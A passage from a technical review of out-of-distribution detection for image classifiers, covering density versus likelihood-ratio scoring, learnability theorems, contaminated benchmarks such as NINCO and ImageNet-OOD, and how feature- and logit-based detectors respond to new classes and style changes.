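That is true if $p_{\text{ood}}$ is uniform, meaning that OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere. The numerator of the ratio is then constant, so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by low density. (Some other choices give the same ranking, such as any wider normal distribution with the same centre when $p_{\text{id}}$ is normal.) In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved that a perfect density model ranks images exactly as an ideal classifier would when telling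 the training images from uniform noise, which looks like the static on an untuned television. They see little reason to expect such a classifier to be informative about photographs of other objects.

A simple example shows how much can go wrong. Each input is a single number, and ID inputs follow the standard normal distribution, $p_{\text{id}} = N(0,1)$. The developer knows this density exactly, so there is no estimation error. The density is highest at zero and falls in both directions, so the density score ranks inputs by their distance from zero, $|x|$. Its AUROC is therefore the probability that a random OOD input is further from zero than a random ID input.

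Suppose first that the OOD inputs follow $N(4,1)$, a normal distribution of the same width centred at 4. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{4}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2 + \left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{4}{\sqrt 2}\right)\right)^2 \approx 0.995$$

Now suppose that the OOD inputs instead cluster tightly around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The AUROC becomes

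$$\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.1) \approx 0.063$$

In about 94% of pairs, the detector scores the OOD input as more normal than the ID input. The density score is far worse than guessing, even though the density model is perfect.

The likelihood ratio gives a different best score in each case. The best score against $N(4,1)$ is $x$, since larger numbers are more likely to have come from the distribution centred at 4. The best score against the narrow distribution is $-|x|$, which makes numbers close to zero the most suspicious.

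| Score | AUROC against $N(4,1)$ | AUROC against $N(0,\,0.1^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Low density, $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.995 | 0.06 |
| Best score for the first case, $x$ | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Best score for the second case, $-\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.005 | 0.94 |

The density score would be nearly perfect on a benchmark that used only $N(4,1)$ and useless on one that used only the narrow distribution, and both results would be correct.

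The narrow distribution comes from Zhang and Wischik, who used it to explain a puzzling finding by Nalisnick and colleagues. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher density to images of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less variance. If so, a good density model should assign SVHN the higher density, and Zhang and Wischik regard the result as a consequence of ordinary probability.

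They also point out that a high density doesn't mean that many samples lie nearby. A standard normal distribution in $D$ dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all of its samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{D}$ from the centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and in that many dimensions the distance would be about 55. The point at the centre would look nothing like a typical sample, even though it has the highest density.

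Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse model of the training data makes a better detector. The ID inputs follow $N(0,1)$, the OOD inputs follow $N(2,1)$, and the developer models the ID data as a normal distribution centred at $\mu$. The correct choice, $\mu = 0$, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving $\mu$ towards minus infinity makes the model a very poor description of the training data but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, because the score then ranks inputs from left to right and the OOD inputs happen to lie to the right.

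They found the same dependence in trained networks. In one test, they reduced the features of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet to 32 directions, computed from ImageNet and one OOD dataset together. The Mahalanobis score became better at detecting that dataset and considerably worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. In another test, they trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class, "OOD", whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on OOD examples is a way of supplying $p_{\text{ood}}$, and it helps to the extent that the examples resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later.

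### Uniform in which coordinates?

A defender of density scoring could accept all this and argue that a uniform $p_{\text{ood}}$ is the neutral choice when nobody knows what to expect. The trouble is that "uniform" has no fixed meaning until someone has chosen how to represent the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, built their case on the formula for how a density changes when a reversible function $f$ re-encodes the data. In one dimension it is:

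$$p_{Z}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

The density goes up where $f$ squeezes points together and down where it spreads them apart.

Suppose a sensor records brightness as a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and every brightness is equally common. The density is 1 everywhere, so no reading is more suspicious than any other. A second sensor records the same light as $z = x^2$, which carries the same information about the scene. A dim reading of $x = 0.1$ becomes $z = 0.01$, where the density is 5, while the brightest reading stays at 1, where the density is 0.5. A density detector attached to the second sensor would therefore treat bright scenes as the unusual ones.

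Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound method, given unlimited data, should give the same result in both encodings, as an ideal classifier would. Density scoring does not. They prove that, under mild conditions, one reversible re-encoding makes the density uniform, so that every input looks equally normal, and another produces almost any chosen ranking. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These results also count against *typicality* tests, which reject inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low.

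Cameras and file formats involve arbitrary encoding choices, even though nobody makes them to confuse a detector. Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with an image of 15,625 generated pixels, nearly all close to black and a few white. Most people would call the white pixels anomalies. But the white pixels occupy a tiny region of colour space, while the blackish ones spread over a region 1,000 times as large. The two groups therefore have the same density, and a density score flags only a particular dark shade of grey.

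The likelihood ratio avoids the problem because re-encoding divides $p_{\text{ood}}$ and $p_{\text{id}}$ by the same factor, which cancels. But as Le Lan and Dinh say, the ratio requires an explicit guess about how the anomalies are distributed.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead attribute the puzzling densities to errors in the fitted models. The disagreement is about whether ID and OOD inputs overlap. If the process behind CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, then a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and any other value is an error. Le Lan and Dinh distrust the assumption that the two datasets are completely separate, because adding even the slightest random noise to either one would make its density positive everywhere. Samples can't be used to determine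 whether they overlap. But Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which OOD distributions are relevant, because OOD inputs could cluster where a detector's score is lowest, whatever score it uses, as the narrow distribution does in the worked example.

Many methods that researchers proposed as repairs for density scoring turn out to contain a guess about $p_{\text{ood}}$. Zhang and Wischik collect several of them and rewrite each as a likelihood ratio with a stand-in for the missing distribution:

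- Some methods use a large collection of miscellaneous photographs as the stand-in, so the detector looks for whatever separates the training images from photographs in general.
- Ren and colleagues alter the training images so as to destroy their content and keep their background. Background features then appear on both sides of the ratio and cancel, which leaves the content.
- Serrà and colleagues use the length of the compressed image file, which corrects for the tendency of simple images to get high densities.
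- Another method uses a model that sees only small patches of an image, so that local texture cancels and larger structures remain.

In each case the stand-in determines what the detector ignores. Zhang and Wischik propose defining the semantic features of the training data as the ones missing from the stand-in. They prefer this to arguing about meaning directly because it leads to a definite score. Choosing the stand-in therefore means choosing the purpose, and they leave open how to find one that works against many kinds of OOD input. Valdenegro-Toro raises a similar concern about the background method, which requires someone to first discover the data's background statistics.

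### What can training data teach on its own?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses learning theory to study whether a good enough algorithm could work out the right rule from ID data without anyone specifying $p_{\text{ood}}$. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to the AUROC.

In their set-up, an algorithm receives samples from an ID distribution, but no OOD samples, and must produce a rule for accepting and rejecting inputs. The set-up also fixes in advance a family of possible situations, each of which pairs an ID distribution with an OOD distribution. Detection is *learnable* for that family if some algorithm, given enough samples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule in every situation in the family. Choosing the family therefore means specifying what the detector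 might have to face.

If the family includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable because ID and OOD inputs can overlap. When they do, the best rule depends on how common OOD inputs are, and a training set without any OOD inputs contains no information about that.

Fang and colleagues showed that the problem remains even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap, at least for the limited sets of rules that are enough for ordinary supervised learning. They conjectured that detection would be learnable for such sets if one of the rules made no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved the conjecture and strengthened the negative result, showing that it holds with no restriction on the rules.

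Their disproof uses simple rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The OOD distribution for each rule always produces the excluded number, which never appears among ID inputs. Anyone who knows that number can detect OOD inputs perfectly, but an algorithm that sees only ID samples can't identify it, since any finite sample leaves infinitely many candidates. If the algorithm rejects every number it hasn't seen, it may reject most ID inputs. If it accepts some unseen numbers, the excluded one may be among them.

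Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguished two standards of learnability. Under the *uniform* standard, one can say in advance how many samples are enough for a given accuracy. Under the weaker *non-uniform* standard, the algorithm stops when it has enough samples, but no fixed number is enough in every situation. The table combines the main results.

| What one assumes about the inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
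|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the ID region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
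| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The method for the second row draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example and accepts any input that falls inside a ball. Every OOD input is farther than $\tau$ from every training example, so the method accepts none of them. With more training examples, the balls cover more of the ID inputs. The guarantee relies on knowing $\tau$ and on a distance measure that puts everything worth rejecting far from everything worth accepting. Photographs of house numbers may meet that condition for a classifier of animals, but a subtly altered copy of a training image doesn't, because the method accepts any copy that is less than $\tau$ from the original.

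Fang and colleagues found another condition related to purpose. When only finitely many ID distributions are possible, as when a developer has a fixed collection of datasets, detection is learnable if and only if each ID distribution has a single rule that is nearly the best against every OOD distribution that might accompany it. They call this condition *compatibility*. In the worked example, the distribution centred at 4 and the narrow one around zero require opposite rules, so a developer who wants to detect both can't expect to learn a suitable rule from ID data.

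The positive results also need careful interpretation. For common types of neural network and inputs that don't overlap, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but the number of possible images the size of those in CIFAR-10 has about 7,400 digits, so a guarantee that assumes unlimited training data is of little practical use.

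All these theorems concern the worst case in a family of situations, so they don't imply that detectors fail on typical data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and popular benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between ID and OOD images. If so, good benchmark results would carry over only to deployments with the same properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect any detection algorithm to work universally, and that different situations need different algorithms.

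### An alarm for anything unusual

There is a reasonable case for a detector that isn't designed for a particular threat. Le Lan and Dinh criticize density scoring, but they grant that defining anomalies by hand can be laborious or impossible, which makes a general automatic method attractive. Li and colleagues mention autonomous driving, where strange inputs are expected but each one is different, so nobody can write down $p_{\text{ood}}$ for all of them. Zhang and Wischik also consider low density a reasonable way to find outliers, because rejecting a hypothesis when the data are improbable under it is fundamental to statistics. They object instead to treating outlier detection and OOD detection as the same thing.

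In the worked example, the density score caught nearly all the inputs from $N(4,1)$ without the developer having to anticipate that distribution. It would have done equally well against $N(-4,1)$, where the specialized score $x$ would have failed badly. A broad alarm performs slightly worse against each expected threat but offers some protection against unexpected ones. If a missed threat would be catastrophic and checking an input takes few resources, the cost rule favours rejecting inputs on slight suspicion.

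Even so, the alarm has a purpose built into it. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, and then what to spend them on. Suppose the developer in the example will tolerate a false-alarm rate of 5%. As Le Lan and Dinh point out, there are infinitely many ways to set aside 5% of a distribution as abnormal. Here are three of them:

| Rejected inputs | Detection rate against $N(4,1)$ | Detection rate against $N(0,\,0.1^2)$ |
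|---|---|---|
| Further than 1.96 from zero | 98% | about 0% |
| Above 1.645 | 99% | about 0% |
| Within 0.063 of zero | about 0% | 47% |

ID data alone give no reason to prefer one of these rules, since each rejects exactly one ID input in 20. Most people would call only the first an alarm for "unusual" inputs, which assumes that dangerous inputs lie far from the centre and that the chosen coordinates measure distance in a relevant way. Both assumptions may well be right for a broken sensor that returns extreme values, but they are less safe for a forged photograph, because the forger has tried to make it look ordinary.

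The alarm's user must also be willing to reject unusual but harmless inputs, such as the bird on snow that Kaur and colleagues count as in-distribution. The same question arises in the theory of learning under distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extra error under a shift as a property of the deployment rather than of training alone, and warns against naming a type of shift without checking that the part supposed to stay stable does. An alarm that measures only an input's distance from the training data can't detect whether the right label, or the model's ability to find it, has changed.

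*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) suggests a complementary approach for cases in which the possible distributions are too varied to describe. Developers can try to establish a particular model's competence, meaning when and where its individual predictions deserve confidence. The alarm can then still respond to causes that nobody foresaw, but its stated purpose is to catch inputs that this model can't handle. With that purpose stated, developers can also judge when an alarm is false. An alarm about a bird on snow, for example, would be false if the classifier reliably recognizes such birds, however rare they were in training.

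## When asked for new classes, what do detectors respond to?

A detector meant to find new classes can score well on a standard benchmark without finding them, because it can tell two image collections apart by their sharpness, colour or framing. Several groups have therefore built tests that change the class and keep everything else as similar as possible.

### Telling datasets apart by their pixels

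Ahmed and Courville showed that a detector can often tell one dataset from another without any information about shapes or objects. They took CIFAR-10 as ID and fitted a mixture of three normal distributions to the pixel values in each colour channel. Their detector, which had no classifier, rejected images whose pixels were improbable under this model. Its average precision was between 97% and almost 100% on four of the five usual OOD datasets.

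The exception was a version of LSUN made of small crops from pictures of scenes, where it reached only 58%. Most of the crops are patches of nearly uniform colour, so their pixel values probably fall well within CIFAR-10's range, as with the house numbers in SVHN. On this dataset, an equally trivial score that ranks images by how few edges they contain gave an average precision of about 87.5%.

Ahmed and Courville recommended holding out one class at a time. They trained a classifier on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, tested whether a detector could pick out images of the tenth, and repeated this for every class. All the images come from the same collection, so differences in camera and processing mostly disappear. The pixel detector's average precision fell to 11%. Random guessing would give 10%, because one test image in ten comes from the held-out class.

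MSP had an average precision of 35% on this test and ODIN 37%. (These figures aren't comparable with the ones for whole datasets, because the mix of ID and OOD images is different.) MSP's precision ranged from 14% when cars were the new class to 49% when deer were. Cars may have been hard to detect because the classifier had still been trained on trucks. MSP did worse on finer distinctions, averaging 21% with six kinds of spider from ImageNet, where guessing would have given 17%.

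Holding out classes doesn't remove every shortcut. Ahmed and Courville point out that people usually photograph ringneck snakes in somebody's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector could respond to the hand or the track. Holding out each class in turn at least prevents one such shortcut from determining the whole result.

They also found that a more accurate classifier isn't always a better detector. When they hid a random patch near the centre of each training image, accuracy on the known classes rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, but average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. When they also trained the network to predict how far an image had been rotated, accuracy rose to 96.8% and average precision to 40.2%. They suggest that predicting rotation makes a network learn more about whole objects and rely less on texture.

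### Test images that contain known objects

Another flaw of the larger benchmarks built on ImageNet is that many of their supposedly OOD images are ID. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

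| Test dataset | Share of images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the labels. Places has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Other images contain a known object by accident, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky", or a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

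Such images can penalize the better classifier. One shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. A vision transformer recognized the oranges confidently enough for the detector to accept the image, and the benchmark counted this as a miss. A weaker network, ResNet-50, classified the image as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so the detector rejected it, and the benchmark counted this as correct. When Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein removed all images with known objects from four test sets, the miss rates of MSP and the Mahalanobis detector fell, in some cases by more than half. The Mahalanobis detector improved more than MSP on all four, so these images had been hiding part of the difference between the two detectors.

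Contamination also limits how well a detector can do for the right reason. Suppose that a share $q$ of the supposed OOD images contain a known object, and that a detector responds only to whether such an object is present. It ranks the other images perfectly but can only guess on the share $q$, so its AUROC is

$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

For Places, this is about 0.70. A detector with a much higher AUROC on Places must be responding to something else, such as whether an image is a wide view of a scene or a close-up of an object.

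Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. A naturalist looking for unfamiliar species would want the flying fox flagged, with or without the oranges. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein avoided such cases in their own dataset, NINCO, by keeping only images with no known object anywhere. They checked each of its 5,879 images, which cover 64 classes, themselves. They also treated pictures of Sumatran orangutans as unusable because ImageNet's class "orangutan" could cover them. When they tried eleven detection methods on NINCO with a wide range of networks, many of the methods did not consistently improve on MSP.

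### Keeping the appearance nearly constant

More than half of NINCO's classes come from wildlife photographs on iNaturalist, which may still look different from ImageNet's pictures. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to remove this difference as well. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection to which ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong, so the ID and OOD images were collected in the same way.

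To prevent contamination, they removed the known classes together with every broader or narrower class, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also left out living things and other ambiguous classes, then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet's by eye. They rejected "aqualung" because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. A final six-hour review removed mislabelled images and left 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors.

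Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Besides MSP, energy and Mahalanobis, there were:

- Max-Logit, which uses the highest logit, and Max-Cosine, a version that ignores the length of the feature vector
- KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space
- ViM, which combines features and logits
- ReAct and ASH-B, which alter the features before computing a score

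The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over the 13 networks. In the first two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet test photographs. In the last column, they are sketches of known objects from the ImageNet-Sketch dataset.

| Detector | OpenImage-O against photographs | ImageNet-OOD against photographs | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
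| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.380 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.369 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source than ImageNet, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points (hundredths of AUROC) and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B does slightly worse than MSP, ViM matches it, and Max-Cosine has the largest gain over it, at 0.9 points. Differences in appearance may not explain the whole change, because the two datasets also contain different new objects, and ImageNet-OOD has no living things.

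The sketches give more direct evidence. Every value in that column is below 0.5, so every detector scores a sketch of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one in most pairs, and ViM does so in 68% of them. MSP comes closest to scoring the two alike, and all eight of the more elaborate detectors are more sensitive than MSP to the change of style. A full-spectrum evaluation, which counts sketches as acceptable, would penalize them for this.

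Sketches might be further from the training photographs than the new objects are. To control for this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran a matched comparison with ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes. They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on a different dataset. They then split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, made up of images at similar distances, and computed each group's AUROC against ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier.

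AUROC rose with distance for both datasets, as expected, but at similar distances the newer detectors were clearly better at detecting renditions of known objects than photographs of new ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also fitted a straight line to each dataset's results. For ViM, energy and ReAct, the 95% confidence intervals for the two intercepts didn't overlap. An intercept is the predicted AUROC at distance zero, so the gap at similar distances seems better evidence than this test. The comparison also assumes that the separate network measures distance fairly for both paintings and photographs.

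A single photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. ResNet-50 classified it correctly with about 100% confidence, and the detectors scored it as more normal than over 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on the bird, ResNet-50 still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. The zoomed picture scored as more normal than 95% of ImageNet-OOD under MSP, but only 84% under energy and about 61% under ViM and ReAct.

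They also ran detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has learned nothing about any class, so they argue that a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on everything. The detectors did on ImageNet-OOD, but they gave heavily blurred ImageNet pictures higher out-of-distribution scores than the originals, and noisy ones lower scores. Some responses to appearance therefore don't depend on training.

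The argument is weaker for detectors like Mahalanobis, which compute class averages from the training images even when the network is untrained. The test also can't explain the ImageNet-R results, because detectors tended to score those images as normal when the network was untrained but scored them as suspicious once it was trained.

Max-Logit does slightly better than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, although the two rank images of new classes almost identically. The advantage comes from ImageNet photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Max-Logit scores these as less likely to be OOD than MSP does, which helps when the task is to find new classes, because the photographs count as ID. It would be a drawback in failure detection, where the detector should reject them.

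### The questions that features and logits answer

Li and colleagues attribute such results to what detectors measure. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training images, and a logit-based detector measures whether the classifier's prediction among the known labels is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input belongs to a new class. Inputs from new classes often do have distant features or uncertain predictions, which is why MSP reaches 0.80 on ImageNet-OOD, but nothing in the training of a classifier ensures this.

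They demonstrated the problem with features by training a network on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate on those classes. It had not been trained on dogs, and their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs. Long and colleagues' theorem predicts the same kind of failure, since training on the three known classes did not require the network to separate cats from dogs.

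To estimate how much of a detector's error comes from missing information, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle. This is a linear classifier that sees the features of both ID and OOD images during training and learns to separate them. No real detector has this advantage. They also computed how well the Mahalanobis detector would do with the best choice of feature directions. They found those directions by principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which data vary most, on ID and OOD features together, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever worked best. The detector's total error then splits into three parts:

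$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{features overlap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant directions}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{best}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Here each $A$ is an AUROC, and "best" means the Mahalanobis detector with the best directions. Choosing the right directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across two ResNets and two vision transformers. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

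So the network had often learned the necessary features, but the detector gave too much weight to other features. The developer can't fix this in advance, because directions chosen for one OOD dataset made the detector worse on other datasets. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two methods designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone, brought little or no improvement with the transformers.

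Li and colleagues call the first part of the error irreducible, meaning that no feature-based method can remove it. That is a little too strong, because their oracle is linear and uses only the last layer before the logits. A curved boundary might separate features that a linear one can't, and a method that uses earlier layers has more information. The oracle is still a useful guide to how well the usual detectors can perform.

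Logits can fail to separate new classes from known ones in two ways. First, some ID images are ambiguous, for example because they show objects from several known classes. When Li and colleagues used only ambiguous images as the ID set, the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD fell to around 0.6. Second, a classifier can be confident about an image of a new class. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Across 14 large networks and three OOD datasets, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

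Two of their other examples are less convincing. Several networks were as confident about the "striped" class of Textures as about ID images, but Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found that this class often shows zebras, one of the classes the networks were trained on. Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, it accepted about 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so a user may want the model to accept these examples.

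### Changing the training or the model

One popular remedy, *outlier exposure*, trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of OOD images. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'), u)$$

The first term rewards correct labels on ID images. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards spreading probability evenly over all the classes, written $u$, for the outliers $x'$. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 this way, using small ImageNet pictures as outliers. It became better at detecting most datasets of new classes, but not MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

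The remedy reduced accuracy on shifted images of the known classes, including blurred and noisy ones, by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. A network that has learned to give low confidence to many kinds of image also gives lower confidence to a blurred truck. A developer who wants a network to classify such images correctly and also reject new classes would be trading one aim against the other.

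Another approach measures *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. One can estimate it by training several networks and seeing where they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though new classes are still just as new. In their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added ID data, approaching that of a single ordinary network. Combining features with logits doesn't reliably help either. Adding the Mahalanobis and MSP scores together worked better than either score alone for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

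Generative models learn how probable an image is, so they don't need a classifier, but someone must still choose which differences between images matter. Li and colleagues imagine training data with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed assigns any particular dog a probability about 100 times lower than any particular cat. This difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other species.

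Their experiments show the same conflict. They fitted a normal distribution to each class of ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance, step by step, with a trivial one. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. They also tested a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. When they scored images by how well the model could restore them from noisy versions, it detected iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, because it could often restore textures it had never seen.

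### Do pre-training and newer methods close the gap?

The strongest reply to this criticism is pre-training on a large and varied collection, which Li and colleagues agree generally helps. A network that has seen more kinds of object may learn more features, including some that separate known classes from new ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, MSP missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50, but 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pre-trained on images from the internet. The energy score's miss rate fell from 78% to 47%. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein also found that pre-training usually helps, especially for methods that use features, but that the kind of pre-training matters a great deal.

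Larger models still have this problem, however. Even with the largest transformer, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best real detector did much worse than the oracle. Li and colleagues found that larger models acquire the missing features very slowly.

Some of the largest gains in detecting new classes come from models that had already seen those classes in pre-training. Among the 54 models that Li and colleagues compared, those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, though their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. ImageNet-OOD is part of ImageNet-21K. Such pre-training helps a developer who expects everyday objects that are missing from the label list but common on the web. The result is little evidence that a detector would recognize a species nobody has photographed before as new.

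Methods published in 2026 also report gains, and two of them are a useful check because their results include clean tests. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides objects into parts and uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. A language model first lists the visible parts of each known class, such as the rim, body, handle and base of a cup. The detector then measures how well regions of the image match those parts and checks whether their arrangement matches stored training images.

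The table compares this detector with two others that use the same CLIP model. MCM is roughly the CLIP equivalent of MSP, and Gap comes from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The usual four datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes, Places and SUN.

| Detector | Usual four datasets | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.902 | 0.736 | 0.783 |
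| Gap | 0.893 | 0.765 | 0.803 |
| Component-based | 0.962 | 0.800 | 0.846 |

The gain over MCM holds on the clean tests, at a little over 6 points on each. This is much more than any detector gained over MSP in the experiments of Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky. All three detectors here share the same pre-training, so pre-training can't account for the difference. Performance is much lower than on the usual datasets, though. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the component-based detector missed 51% of ImageNet-OOD, compared with 81% for MCM.

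The score of 0.962 is suspiciously high. Places, Textures and iNaturalist include some images of known objects, so a detector that responded only to the absence of known objects would average about 0.9 over the four datasets, even if SUN had no such images. The rest of the score must come from other differences between these collections and ImageNet. The method is also slow, processing about 1.5 images per second compared with 89 for MCM.

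The second method fails the check. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder for each of several layers of an ImageNet classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents another network's activity with only a limited number of units active at a time. The detector compares an image's active units with the average for the predicted class and rejects the image if they differ too much.

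With a vision transformer, this method averaged 0.924 over eight datasets of new classes, and the best of seven older detectors, which did not include MSP, averaged 0.894. But on NINCO it scored 0.873 against 0.872 for Relative Mahalanobis, and the two tied on SSB-hard. The average gain comes mostly from Textures, handwritten digits, small grey pictures of clothing and medical images from COVID patients, all of which look very unlike ImageNet photographs. Without those four datasets, the average lead over Relative Mahalanobis shrinks to about 0.003. With a ResNet-50, the method scored 0.784 on NINCO, behind four of the seven older detectors.

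Karmacharya and colleagues also compared the transformer's layers. Textures and corrupted ImageNet photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers, which capture simpler patterns, while NINCO was easiest to detect in the final layer. Adding earlier layers to the final one raised the AUROC on every dataset, so the earlier layers contain useful information that the usual detectors don't use. But for spotting unfamiliar animals among familiar ones, switching from Relative Mahalanobis to this method would barely improve detection with the transformer and would worsen it with the ResNet.

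## When should a change in appearance be rejected rather than tolerated?

In the ImageNet-OOD tests, every detector scored a sketch of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one in most pairs. That is a fault if the detector's job is to find new classes, but rejecting the sketches may be right if the classifier can't name the objects in them. Researchers disagree about whether finding new classes or rejecting images the classifier gets wrong should come first.

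Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) argue in *ClusterMine* that an ideal detector should be sensitive to new classes but tolerate changes of camera, background or style. A classifier's ability to recognize dogs in the rain is of little use if its detector rejects every rainy photograph. Yang and colleagues note that researchers more often use sensory changes to test how well a model generalizes, because the set of labels stays the same.

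Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that in high-risk uses such as medicine, detectors should reject a prediction when a change in appearance hides, distorts or removes the visual cues that the task needs. The possible labels stay the same, but the image no longer contains enough information to choose between them. Anthony and colleagues would reject the prediction even if the model gave the right label by coincidence.

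### Counting shifted images as in-distribution

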